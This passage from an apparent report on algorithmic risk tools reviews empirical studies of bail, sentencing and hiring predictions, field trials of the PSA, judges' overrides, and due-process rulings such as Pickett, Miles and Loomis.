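The working paper also reports smaller gains in a national dataset, where crime could fall by 18.8% or jailing by 24.5%. In its comparison, machine learning produced a 25% larger gain than logistic regression, the older method behind many risk checklists, so the simpler method would deliver about four-fifths of the gain. A court that can't maintain a complex model or explain one to defendants might reasonably accept the smaller gain.

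All these figures come from simulations in which courts follow the model in every case. Kleinberg and colleagues used full compliance to measure how much room for improvement there was, not to propose it as a policy, and they noted that the effect of a real decision aid depends on how judges respond to it. The simulations also leave out alternatives to jail such as court reminders.

### Omitted payoffs

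A judge might reject the model's ranking because of a goal that the model's target leaves out, called an omitted payoff. For example, a judge may release a defendant with a high risk of missing court because that person poses little risk of violence. If the test counts only missed court dates, the model can look better than the judge merely because the test ignores part of the judge's job.

Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail partly to limit this problem. They warned against drawing the same conclusion about sentencing, where more of the judge's goals lie outside the prediction. Even at bail hearings, judges may care about violence or racial inequality, so the team checked whether the model's gains came at the expense of these goals. They found reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime, and a version of the policy that also jailed a smaller percentage of Black and Hispanic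 defendants. These checks make it less likely that the judges were simply pursuing a different objective, but they cannot rule out goals that nobody measured.

The result on race compares the model with judges, so a city could reduce racial disparities by adopting a model and still have a discriminatory system. Arnold and colleagues tested a machine learning model on New York data. When set to release 73% of defendants overall, the model recommended release 8 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct, although its training data did not include race. This gap accounted for 77% of the racial disparity in its recommendations. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite an estimate that discrimination explains about two-thirds of the disparity in judges' release decisions.

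### Why a model of the judges did better than the judges

Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to predict judges' decisions rather than defendants' behavior. Following its predictions would have reduced crime more than the judges' actual decisions did.

This is surprising, because the imitation learned everything from the judges and had none of their private information. It does better because it averages their decisions. Suppose a judge usually releases people with a certain record but jails a few whose manner is irritating. The imitation learns the usual decision and drops the exceptions. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's notation, it discards both the private information U and the noise ε. Since decisions improved, the noise must have done more harm, on average, than the private information did good.

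Other research suggests where such noise comes from. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a study in which judges in Louisiana imposed sentences about 6% longer after upset losses by the state university's football team. In another, a 10-degree rise in temperature made immigration judges 7% less likely to rule for an applicant. Any consistent rule would remove these effects, even if its decisions were no better than the judge's on an ordinary day.

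An average can also hide judges who use private information well, so researchers have to examine judges individually to know whose decisions a model would improve.

### Mistakes that private information cannot explain

*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) reanalyzed the same data using a method Rambachan had developed. The method allows for the possibility that judges have private information of any kind and weigh errors in any way, provided that the weights depend only on a few recorded traits, such as race, age or the severity of the charge.

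A judge who predicts accurately has a single threshold for defendants who are alike on those few traits. Rambachan and Ludwig divided defendants into ten bands of predicted risk. Under an accurate judge, released defendants in any band should miss court at a rate no higher than the threshold, and jailed defendants in any band would have missed it at a rate no lower. Suppose released defendants in the riskiest band miss court 45% of the time, while jailed defendants in the safest band would have missed it at most 30% of the time. The threshold would have to be at least 45% and at most 30%, so no set of values or private information can justify the judge's choices.

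Lenient judges make it possible to calculate the "at most" figure. In the earlier table, 14 of the defendants released by the lenient judge missed court. Even if all 15 in jail would have missed it too, the total would be 29. The strict judge saw comparable defendants, and 11 of those released missed court. So at most 18 of the 25 defendants the strict judge jailed, or 72%, would have missed court if released.

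Rambachan and Ludwig applied the test to the 25 judges with the most cases, all of whom had heard at least 5,000. They found that at least 20% of these judges made systematic prediction mistakes. Those judges underreacted to risk, treating low-risk and high-risk defendants too much alike. The true share could be higher, because the test detects only mistakes that no private information could explain. But some apparent mistakes could reflect values the test does not allow for. For example, a judge may think jail is especially harmful for defendants who care for small children, and child care may also make those defendants more likely to miss court. Releasing them would look like a failure to see their risk.

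For judges who made systematic mistakes, replacing their decisions with a statistical rule did at least as well as the status quo under a range of assumptions about the cost of jail. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the results of replacing every judge's decisions were ambiguous because they depended on how policymakers weighed the two kinds of error. A court that wanted the clearest gains would help the judges who make systematic mistakes, which requires tracking decisions by judge. The figures predate New York's 2019 bail reform, which changed when judges could set bail, so today's judges may make different mistakes.

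### How accurate are the tools that courts use?

The New York model was a research project, and most courts use simpler tools. Researchers usually summarize a tool's accuracy with the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen person who goes on to have the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

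Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, that found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. The two-level score from the fairness example shows what the top of that range means. In group A, 62.5% of people who would engage in misconduct had a high score, as did 15.6% of harmless people. The AUC is then

0.625 × 0.844 + ½ × (0.625 × 0.156 + 0.375 × 0.844) ≈ 0.73.

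The first term covers pairs that the score ranks correctly, and the second covers ties. In that example, half of the people with high scores were harmless. A tool with this accuracy can help a court rank a large group of defendants, but it supports few confident conclusions about any one of them.

The AUC measures only ranking. Halving every predicted probability would leave it unchanged, but a judge who releases everyone below a 20% risk would then release many more people. Calibration tests would catch that error, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that few validation studies report them. Simple accuracy, the share of correct predictions, can mislead even more. If fewer than 5% of arrestees reoffend, a useless tool that predicts no one will reoffend is more than 95% accurate.

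A model with a modest AUC may still predict better than a judge. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe a study in which judges in Essex County, New Jersey, predicted the recidivism of 960 defendants in 1977 and 1978. Twenty years later, the correlation between the predictions and what happened was only about 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In online experiments, members of the public have sometimes matched algorithms. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi attribute one strong result partly to immediate feedback after each prediction, which judges don't get. Participants without feedback did considerably worse.

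Ludwig and Mullainathan note, however, that some deployed algorithms were no more accurate than the judges whose errors they were supposed to correct. They blame poor design, including neglect of selective labels and omitted payoffs, more than machine learning itself. The New York results therefore give a court no reason to trust whatever product a vendor offers, and the court would need to compare that product with its own judges.

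### Why hiring is harder to study

Employers have even less complete data than courts. Judges in New York released nearly three-quarters of defendants, so most cases had an outcome, but a company that hires one of 200 applicants learns how only one person performs. A stricter bail rule can be tested on past cases because the additional people it would jail were released, and their behavior is on record. A company testing a different hiring rule still has to fill the job, so replacing the person it hired means choosing someone whose work it has never seen. It also cannot use differences between recruiters, as the New York study used differences between judges, unless it assigns applicants to recruiters at random.

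Models can also omit a wider range of payoffs in hiring. A model that predicts sales may select people who drive their colleagues away. Kleinberg and colleagues caution that a rule can improve one narrow aspect of hiring without improving the overall result. They also criticize earlier comparisons of people with statistical rules for largely ignoring selective labels.

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) describes a way to collect some of the missing data. A conventional model favors applicants who resemble past successes, so the company learns little about anyone else. The paper's alternative adds a bonus for uncertainty. Suppose applicants from familiar colleges have an estimated 30% chance of earning a job offer, give or take 2 points, and those from unfamiliar colleges have a 25% chance, give or take 10. A conventional model selects the first group for interviews.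 A model that ranks applicants by the top of each range compares 32% with 35% and selects some of the second group. If those applicants do badly, the estimate for their group falls, its uncertainty shrinks, and the model goes back to selecting the first group.

Li and colleagues tested both approaches on applications for professional jobs at a Fortune 500 company. Both models selected candidates more likely to earn an offer than those the company's recruiters had chosen. The conventional model selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants, while the exploring model increased diversity. But an offer reflects the company's judgment of a candidate, so the study doesn't show whether the models' picks would have done better work.

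Inconsistent recruiters can provide similar exploration by accident. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* presents a mathematical model in which noise in human decisions helps an algorithm correct human bias. If a recruiter who usually rejects graduates of a certain college occasionally hires one, an algorithm can learn from those exceptions, which it couldn't do if the recruiter rejected them all. According to the paper, this process eliminates bias completely only under extreme conditions, so algorithms should be expected to reduce bias rather than remove it.

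Dismissal decisions have better data in one respect, because a company sees the later performance of everyone it keeps. But if a warehouse dismisses every worker whose rate stays below a quota, it can't observe how many would have recovered. If some supervisors give slow workers another month and others don't, the company could compare the supervisors much as Kleinberg and colleagues compared lenient and strict judges. It would first have to check that the lenient supervisors' workers were similar to everyone else's. A supervisor might also have a high recovery rate because of an easier shift rather than the extra month.

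## What happens when a human keeps the final say?

The simulated gains in New York are based on full compliance, but real judges and managers reject some recommendations. A person and a model together can do better or worse than the model alone, depending on which recommendations the person rejects. Some field studies compare people who see a model's advice with people who don't. Others test whether overrides improve on the recommendations they replace.

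### The Dane County trial

A randomized trial of the PSA in Dane County assigned cases over 30 months between 2017 and 2019, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). A court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, and Imai and colleagues explain that this numbering in effect randomized which cases came with a PSA report.

Ben-Michael and colleagues analyzed 1,891 first-arrest cases from the trial.

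| Tool's recommendation and judge's decision | Judge did not see the PSA (943 cases) | Judge saw the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Tool cash bail, judge signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Tool signature bond, judge cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| **Agreement** | **69.9%** | **75.5%** |

Seeing the PSA raised judges' agreement rate by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the true effect probably lies between about 2 and 10 points. The agreement rate was 70% for judges who did not see the PSA, though some summaries give that figure for judges who did.

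Judges set cash bail for 25.2% of arrestees when they did not see the PSA report and 25.6% when they did, although the tool recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases. The report seems to have moved some decisions toward cash bail and about as many toward signature bonds. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that judges who saw the report were more lenient with women, while their decisions about men changed little.

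To measure accuracy, Ben-Michael and colleagues counted false positives, which here are unnecessary cash bail orders, and false negatives, which are signature bonds for people who then miss court or commit a crime. Selective labels hide the false positives. Random assignment gets around the problem, because both halves of the trial should contain the same share of harmless people. Suppose harmless people with signature bonds make up 55% of cases without the PSA and 57% with it. Unnecessary cash bail must then be 2 points lower with the PSA, even though nobody knows its level in either half. In symbols, where FP is the share of harmless people who get cash bail and TN the share of harmless people who get signature bonds,

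FP(with) − FP(without) = TN(without) − TN(with).

The method assumes that the report affects arrestees only through the judge's decision. A judge who announced a high score in court might frighten the arrestee into behaving, which would violate the assumption.

The PSA did not significantly change the judges' error rate for missed court dates, new arrests or new violent arrests. If the report changed about 6 decisions in 100, even perfect advice could have prevented only about 6 errors per 100 cases. The final results could differ, because the version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2025 still uses interim data, and the cases analyzed are about 40% of those enrolled.

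### Would the tool have done better alone?

No group in the trial had its bail set by the tool alone, but the tool's recommendation was recorded in every case. The tool would have made the same errors as the judge wherever the two agreed, so comparing them depends only on the cases where they disagreed. The outcome is known when the judge gave a signature bond against the tool's advice, but when the judge imposed cash bail against that advice, no one can observe what would have happened under a signature bond, a problem called selective labels. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated a range of possible results, from the most to the least favorable to the tool.

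Researchers found that the tool alone would have imposed substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judges did, especially on non-white arrestees. Its rate of mistaken signature bonds did not differ significantly from the judges' rate, but its overall error rate for violent crime was significantly higher.

That last result is largely due to the tool's harshness. Only about 5% of arrestees had a new violent arrest, so almost no one added to the cash bail group would have been violent. Counting errors equally also assumes that an unnecessary bail order is as bad as a violent crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore tested different ratios of how bad an unnecessary bail order is to how bad the crime or missed court date is. For violent crime, the evidence favored judges over the tool at ratios of at least 0.35. For missed court dates, the threshold was 1.63. Below those thresholds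 the comparison was ambiguous, and the evidence did not favor the tool at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. A county that considers a violent crime 50 times as bad as an unnecessary bail order has a ratio of 0.02, so the trial does not establish whether judges or the tool would be better for that county.

The team also tested Meta's language model Llama 3. They gave it the facts used to calculate the PSA, told it to act as a Dane County judge, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail and give reasons. It too was harsher than the judges: it imposed unnecessary cash bail more often and had a higher overall error rate. This is weak evidence about language models in general, because Llama 3 is an older model, released in April 2024, that did not have the affidavit or the lawyers' arguments and had not been trained on local outcomes. But it does show that a general-purpose model with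 a plausible prompt can be a poor substitute for a judge.

Ben-Michael and colleagues then looked for when judges would benefit from seeing the PSA. With new arrests as the outcome, the best rule was to show it only when both six-point scores were fairly high and the violence flag was on. Even this rule lowered the error rate by only about one percentage point.

### A second trial, with harsher judges

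*Triage Score* analyzes a similar trial in four Utah counties, with 9,855 first-arrest cases. The judges worked from paper files and were much harsher than the tool recommended. Judges who did not see the PSA released about 18% of arrestees without cash bail, and those who saw it released about 24%. The tool recommended release without cash bail for about 66%. The paper's figures imply that agreement with the tool rose from roughly 42% to 48%, an increase close to Dane County's but from a much lower starting point.

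Whether the Utah judges decided better with the PSA depends on what cash bail accomplishes. *Triage Score* classifies people by what they would do under each decision. Some would commit a crime under either decision, and some under neither. Others would commit one only if released, and a few only if given cash bail. An ordinary risk score does not distinguish people who would commit a crime only if released from those who would commit one either way, although the court has a reason to impose cash bail only on the first group.

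The paper tests many combinations of weights. As the weight given to avoiding cash bail rises, more of the combinations favor judges who saw the PSA, because those judges used cash bail less. Other combinations favor judges who did not see it or leave the answer unclear. The calculations rest on the assumption that the researchers accounted for everything that influenced both the judges' decisions and the outcomes. That assumption is more plausible in Utah than in most courts because the team obtained the same files the judges saw, including the affidavits.

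### Do overrides add anything?

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) reached a less favorable conclusion about judges. They studied bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city, one of the first in the country to adopt a pretrial risk assessment. Judges there often overrode the assessment's recommendations, for both low-risk and high-risk defendants.

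The study compares each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. Judges who override only because they prefer to release more or fewer people should then have the same rate of misconduct among released defendants as the algorithm. Judges who override because they forecast better should have a lower rate, and those who forecast worse should have a higher one. To estimate misconduct among defendants whom the algorithm would release but the judge jailed, Angelova and colleagues extended the trend across judges, as Arnold and colleagues did in New York.

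In the 2023 working paper, judges' overrides of the algorithm raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15% of the average rate. If a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants and there are 112 cases of misconduct, there would be about 95 if an algorithm released the same number. Nearly 70% of judges would have had less misconduct if they had chosen their overrides at random. Both the working paper and the later version by Angelova and colleagues in the *Review of Economic Studies* report that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it and 10% did better.

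The successful judges overrode the algorithm no more often than the less successful ones, and for similar-looking defendants. Angelova and colleagues attribute the successful judges' advantage to private information. Their evidence comes from models of each group's decisions, built from recorded facts alone. The successful judges did better than the model of their own decisions, so whatever they used beyond the record helped. The less successful judges did worse than their model, much as the New York judges did worse than a model that imitated them.

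Less skilled judges gave too much weight to facts that are only weakly related to risk, such as an out-of-state address. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they jailed more low-risk people in other cases, with no detectable improvement in misconduct rates. They also set money bail more often, while skilled judges were more likely to order counseling or treatment for addiction. In a survey, skilled judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less skilled judges on demographic factors such as race. The skilled judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

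The estimates rely on extending trends to people whom judges jailed, and on knowing the judges' goals. The results held under other ways of extending the trends, and with missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes as the outcome. Goals that judges didn't record could still explain some overrides, though the city's bail law lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct.

### Why the studies disagree

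Judges did better than the tool in the Dane County study, but the algorithm did better than most judges in the mid-Atlantic study. Part of the difference comes from how each study treats harshness. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the PSA using the recommendations of Dane County's own grid, which recommended cash bail more often than judges imposed it. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm to match each judge's release rate, so their comparison tests only how well it ranks people.

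In a made-up example, 20 of 100 defendants would miss court if released without cash bail.

| | Cash bail | Unnecessary cash bail | Missed court dates after release | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 25 | 17 | 12 | 29 |
| Tool with its local grid | 36 | 25 | 9 | 34 |
| Same tool at the judge's rate | 25 | 16 | 11 | 27 |

The tool makes more errors than the judge when it uses its local grid, but fewer when it is set to match the judge's rate. A county with these figures would do better to change its grid than to discard its scores. It is unknown whether the real PSA would do better than the judge in such a comparison in Dane County.

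The tools and courtrooms also differ. The mid-Atlantic city had its own risk assessment. Dane County's judges could hear from lawyers about an arrestee's job and family, and they could outperform even a good tool if they used that information as well as the best 10% of judges in the other study. Utah's judges decided without a hearing, so they had fewer facts that could justify an override.

The studies also measure different decisions. In Dane County the choice was between cash bail and a signature bond, and some defendants given cash bail pay it and go home. Angelova and colleagues looked at whether the defendant was released or detained. A judge might be good at deciding who needs a financial incentive to return to court but poor at setting an amount that the right people can pay.

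The headline findings are also about separate questions. If judges mostly ignore a report, it can have no detectable effect on accuracy, even in a court where they would do better to follow it.

### When judges have other goals

Overrides can also look like errors because the judge is pursuing a goal that the evaluation leaves out. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found evidence of this in Virginia. In the early 2000s the state added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines, partly to keep low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies out of jail and prison.

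The scores influenced judges. Defendants just below the cutoff for a recommended alternative to incarceration were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges gave an alternative to fewer than half of the defendants recommended for one. Sentences rose for defendants with higher scores and fell for those with lower scores, which left the overall incarceration rate unchanged. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that recidivism fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

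The tool gave young defendants higher scores because young people reoffend more often, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they see young people as less culpable. Adopting the tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and would have raised it by 15 if judges had always followed it. Judges who resisted the tool in these cases objected to basing incarceration on risk alone, so a more accurate forecast would not have changed their minds.

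Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier research may have overestimated how often judges make prediction errors. Their argument is strongest for sentencing, where judges can legitimately consider culpability. At a bail hearing, reluctance to jail a 19-year-old may be humane, but it is harder to justify under a law that allows the judge to consider only risk.

Judges also vary widely in how closely they follow the tools, according to a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) on reforms in Virginia and Kentucky. The brief finds that the reforms had little or no effect on incarceration rates in either state. In Virginia, racial disparities did not detectably change statewide, but they grew in the courts that responded most to the scores, partly because judges there were more lenient toward white defendants with high scores than toward Black defendants with the same scores.

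### Recommendations as protection from blame

Kentucky's reform also lets researchers separate the effect of a risk score from the effect of a recommendation. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail decisions there from 2011 to 2013. Judges set bail in brief phone calls with court employees, who told them whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law began recommending release without money bail for all defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges could depart from it by saying a few words.

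Decisions to release without money bail rose by about 50% for low-risk and moderate-risk cases, compared with high-risk cases, which had no recommendation. The recommendation restated a risk level judges already knew, so it should have had no effect if they cared only about forecasts. Some of the increase could have come from the law's requirement that judges consider the risk level, since not all of them had done so before. Albright estimated that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the remaining cases, she attributed a 30% to 40% increase to the recommendation itself, for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk.

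Her explanation is that judges risk less blame for a mistake when they can point to a recommendation. If someone they release then commits a crime, some of the blame shifts to whoever designed the recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac suggest a similar effect in Virginia, where sentences for sex offenses fell after the state adopted a tool that could only authorize longer ones. Judges told them that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than jailing someone who would not have reoffended.

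The Kentucky data fit this explanation but don't prove it. A judge who read the recommendation as the legislature's view of good policy might have followed it without thinking about blame. In the trials, Utah judges used cash bail less after seeing a tool more lenient than they were, while Dane County judges did not use it noticeably more after seeing a harsher one. We would expect this pattern if protection from blame influenced judges, but the comparison is loose because the two courts differ in many other ways.

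Releasing more defendants without money bail may not reduce the jail population much, because some of them would have paid bail and been released anyway. Albright found that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with identical scores.

### Hiring managers and recruiters

Employers face the same question when a manager can overrule a job test. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 companies that introduced a test for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red. Hiring a yellow applicant while a green one was available, for example, counted as an exception. Managers who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner. If those managers had useful private information, their hires should have stayed longer. Angelova and colleagues cite the study as evidence that discretion may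 make hiring decisions less accurate.

Length of employment is an incomplete measure, since a manager might accept a shorter stay to get a better worker. The result is also an average across managers. An employer that wanted to keep useful overrides could ask managers to record a reason for each one, then check how those hires turned out.

A person can also keep the decision while a machine gathers the evidence. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, ran a field experiment with a recruitment firm and about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In every group, human recruiters evaluated the interviews and decided whom to hire.

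AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more still employed after 30 days. Transcripts showed that the AI interviews drew out more information relevant to hiring. Recruiters scored those interviews higher but relied more on a standardized test when deciding whom to hire. Given the choice, 78% of applicants picked the AI interviewer.

The experiment compares two ways of informing a human decision, so it does not show whether the AI would have chosen better hires than the recruiters. It suggests that an employer can gain from automation without handing over the decision, at least for jobs with many applicants and a short, standard interview. Dismissals are different because a supervisor may have watched the employee work for months, which gives the supervisor more private information than a recruiter has but also more time to develop a grudge.

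### Results across many experiments

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest synthesis, combined the results of 106 experiments covering many tasks outside courts and hiring. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever performed better alone, the person or the AI. Neuroscience News' *When Human-AI Teams Thrive and When They Don’t* reports that AI alone beat the teams on decision tasks, while the teams did best on creative tasks such as generating text and images.

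When people outperformed the AI, the combination tended to beat both, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to reduce its performance. The mid-Atlantic findings fit this pattern, since the algorithm outperformed most judges and their overrides made decisions worse. The Dane County findings fit less well, because the judges did better than the tool but gained nothing measurable from seeing it. The experiments in the synthesis date from 2020 to 2023, and many used volunteers on short tasks, so they are weaker evidence about experienced officials or current AI systems.

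Practice with feedback may help people decide when to override an AI. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that people who learn the correct answer after each case can better judge their own accuracy and the AI's, and combine the two judgments more effectively. A court could send judges regular reports on their overrides, but the reports could cover only the people they released, because the court can't observe what detained people would have done if released (the "selective labels" problem).

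## What does due process require when a score enters a criminal case?

The field studies measure accuracy over thousands of cases, but a defendant usually complains that the court made a mistake in their own case and gave them no fair chance to correct it. Due process is meant to prevent this. How much procedure it requires depends on what the person stands to lose, so a score raises different problems when police look for a suspect, when a judge sets bail or passes sentence, and when a board considers parole.

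### The Mathews test at a bail hearing

American courts often decide how much procedure is due by weighing three factors from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 U.S. Supreme Court case about Social Security disability payments. The factors are the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistaken decision together with the likely value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. The Court held that officials could stop payments before holding an evidentiary hearing, partly because a person who won the later hearing would receive full back payment, according to the encyclopedia entry *Mathews v. Eldridge 424 U.S. 319 (1976)*.

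A bail hearing differs on that point because no later ruling can give back a week spent in jail or a job lost during it. The defendant's private interest is therefore stronger, and correcting an error matters much more before detention than after it.

A score can lead to error in different ways, which call for different safeguards. The clerk may have given the defendant a missed court date that belongs to someone with the same name, which the defendant can catch only by seeing the inputs. The tool may be miscalibrated for local defendants, which takes a validation study to discover. Or the score may be correct for people with that record but omit something important about this defendant, such as a relative who will drive them to court. The defendant then needs a chance to explain this, preferably with a lawyer.

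Suppose that in 1,000 hearings, errors in the record would send 10 people to jail unnecessarily for 10 days each. Giving every defendant five minutes to check the inputs to their score would take about 83 hours of court time and could prevent up to 100 days in jail. Most people would consider that worthwhile. Access to source code would help defendants little with the PSA, whose scoring table is public, but might help a lot with a tool whose weights are secret.

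Courts apply Mathews to only some questions in a criminal case. In Medina v. California (1992), the Supreme Court judged a state's rules of criminal procedure by whether they offended a fundamental principle of justice, not by the Mathews test. In United States v. Salerno (1987), the leading case on pretrial detention, the Court upheld a federal law that let judges detain dangerous defendants, partly because the law gave defendants a lawyer, a chance to testify and cross-examine witnesses, and written reasons. The law also required the government to prove its case for detention by clear and convincing evidence.

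That standard of proof is awkward to apply to a risk score, because even clear and convincing evidence for a forecast does not establish how much risk justifies jail. Harris County's hurried hearings gave defendants little chance to dispute either the forecast or the threshold.

### Investigation and trade secrets

A score can affect a case before any judge sees it. Police who run a photograph through facial recognition software get a list of faces ranked by similarity, and may then concentrate on one person. Under Brady v. Maryland (1963), due process requires prosecutors to disclose evidence favorable to the accused. New Jersey's rules go further and require broad disclosure before trial. But the company that made the software may consider how it works a trade secret.

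New Jersey's courts have examined this conflict in some detail. Corey Pickett faced charges over a fatal shooting in Jersey City in 2017. Some of the DNA in the case did not meet the criteria for traditional analysis, so prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, a private laboratory. Its program, TrueAllele, calculates how much more or less likely the DNA data would be if a suspect, rather than an unrelated person, had contributed to the sample. It identified Pickett as a source of DNA on a revolver and a ski mask. His lawyers asked for the source code before cross-examining the company's co-founder, but the trial judge refused.

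The New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021) reversed that decision. The court held that a defendant who shows a "particularized need" may examine the code under a protective order, which limits how the defense can use and share it. Judges must consider whether the request has a rational basis (including expert support), how specific it is, how the court can protect the company's property, and any other relevant facts. The court reasoned that intellectual property law exists to stop competitors from stealing commercial information, and gives a company no reason to hide relevant information from a defendant in a hearing on the software's reliability.

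Earlier reviews of forensic software supported the court's concern. Outside experts had found significant errors in the code of a breathalyzer used in New Jersey. A 2017 review found that a DNA program New York City had used in thousands of prosecutions was unreliable and did not work as intended. A program can perform well in a validation study and still contain a coding error that affects an unusual sample, so published accuracy figures are not always a substitute for examining the code.

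In *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023), the New Jersey Appellate Division extended this reasoning to facial recognition. Software had matched Arteaga's mugshot with grainy footage of a 2019 robbery at a cell phone store, and police had little other evidence, according to Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops’ use* (2024). Arteaga said he had never been to New Jersey. The court granted his request for 13 items, including the source code, the error rates, the edited versions of the photograph and the full list of candidates. EPIC's *NJ Court Says Defendant Entitled to Detailed Discovery* (2023) notes that he was entitled to this information even though the New York police had run the search.

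Other defendants then asked for the same 13 items, and on June 24, 2026, the state's highest court limited the precedent. The defendant in that case, Tybear Miles, was charged with murder after a shooting in Jersey City. An informant had recognized a man in street footage, whom he knew by a nickname, and supplied the man's Instagram username. Police then ran the profile photograph through facial recognition. People who knew Miles later identified him in other footage, but no witness named him as the shooter. One search ranked him eighth on a list of ten possible matches. The opinion describes the other search inconsistently. In one place the top results are five images of Miles, and in another the matches are five other people.

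In *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026), prosecutors argued before the New Jersey Supreme Court that the search was only an investigative tool, which they would not use at trial, and that the informant would have led them to Miles anyway. The justices unanimously rejected that argument. They required prosecutors to identify the software, its version, its operator and its database, and to disclose the photograph police submitted, any edits to it and the results. Miles could use this material to question the police investigation, challenge the later identifications, or argue that another person on the list was the killer. The justices expected most defendants to need at least this basic information for a fair trial.

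They did not let Miles have the source code yet. His own lawyer had said he did not know how helpful it would be, and the trial judge had never asked whether Miles had a particularized need for it. This limit seems reasonable because the state can easily disclose the name of the software and the list of candidates, which could help almost any defendant, whereas few could use the code without an expert. But a defendant may need some proprietary information to show why he needs the rest.

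The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that facial recognition misidentifications have led to at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States.

### Sentencing and State v. Loomis

A convicted defendant still has a right to a sentence based on accurate information. The best-known ruling on risk scores at sentencing is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

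Prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The other charges were dismissed, but the plea agreement allowed the judge to consider them. A report prepared for sentencing included scores from COMPAS, the commercial risk tool, which rated Loomis a high risk on all three of its scales. The report also included a warning that the scores were not intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether to incarcerate someone.

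The judge nonetheless mentioned the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to a total of six years in confinement and five under supervision. Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing on three grounds.

Loomis argued that he couldn't check the accuracy of a score whose formula was secret. Northpointe, the developer, did not disclose how COMPAS weighs its factors. Loomis compared himself to defendants who never saw the reports their judges had relied on. The court found the comparison imperfect because Loomis and the judge had the same report. He could verify the 21 questions and answers the report listed about his past, including his 12 earlier arrests.

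Checking the answers would not show whether the formula used them sensibly. If COMPAS gave too much weight to arrests that never led to a conviction, Loomis could confirm that he had 12 arrests but could not discover that they were weighted too heavily. The court also had little evidence about the tool's accuracy in Wisconsin, where nobody had completed a validation study. A New York study had found the tool's accuracy satisfactory. In California, a 2007 study found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted recidivism among the state's prisoners. A 2010 study there found it reliable, though its violence scale fell short of the conventional standard. The justices said they were in no position to evaluate this research.

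Loomis also argued that a score based on group data denied him an individualized sentence. The court agreed that this could be a problem if the score determined the sentence, but considered the score useful as one piece of information among several. It noted that Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with such assessments in about 10% of cases, and it expected judges to use similar discretion.

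Secrecy also prevented the two sides from agreeing on how COMPAS used gender, which Loomis had objected to. He believed that the tool treated being male as a risk factor, which would raise a man's score. The state said that it compared each person with others of the same gender, which could lower a man's score. For example, a man whose raw total is higher than that of 85% of all offenders but only 75% of male offenders would score 9 out of 10 in a combined ranking and 8 in a ranking of men. The court therefore did not know whether the use of gender had hurt or helped Loomis. It upheld the practice anyway, reasoning that taking gender into account makes predictions more accurate, and found no proof that the judge had relied on gender. Loomis had not brought a separate claim under the Equal Protection Clause, which might have required a stronger justification.

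The court affirmed the sentence but restricted how judges may use COMPAS. A score may help a judge divert low-risk people from prison, assess whether someone can live safely under supervision, and set the terms of that supervision. It may not determine whether to incarcerate a person or how severe the sentence should be, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether community supervision is safe. The judge must also explain the other factors that independently support the sentence. Every sentencing report that includes COMPAS scores must state these limits and warn the judge that:

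- the developer has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how the tool weighs factors and calculates scores;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
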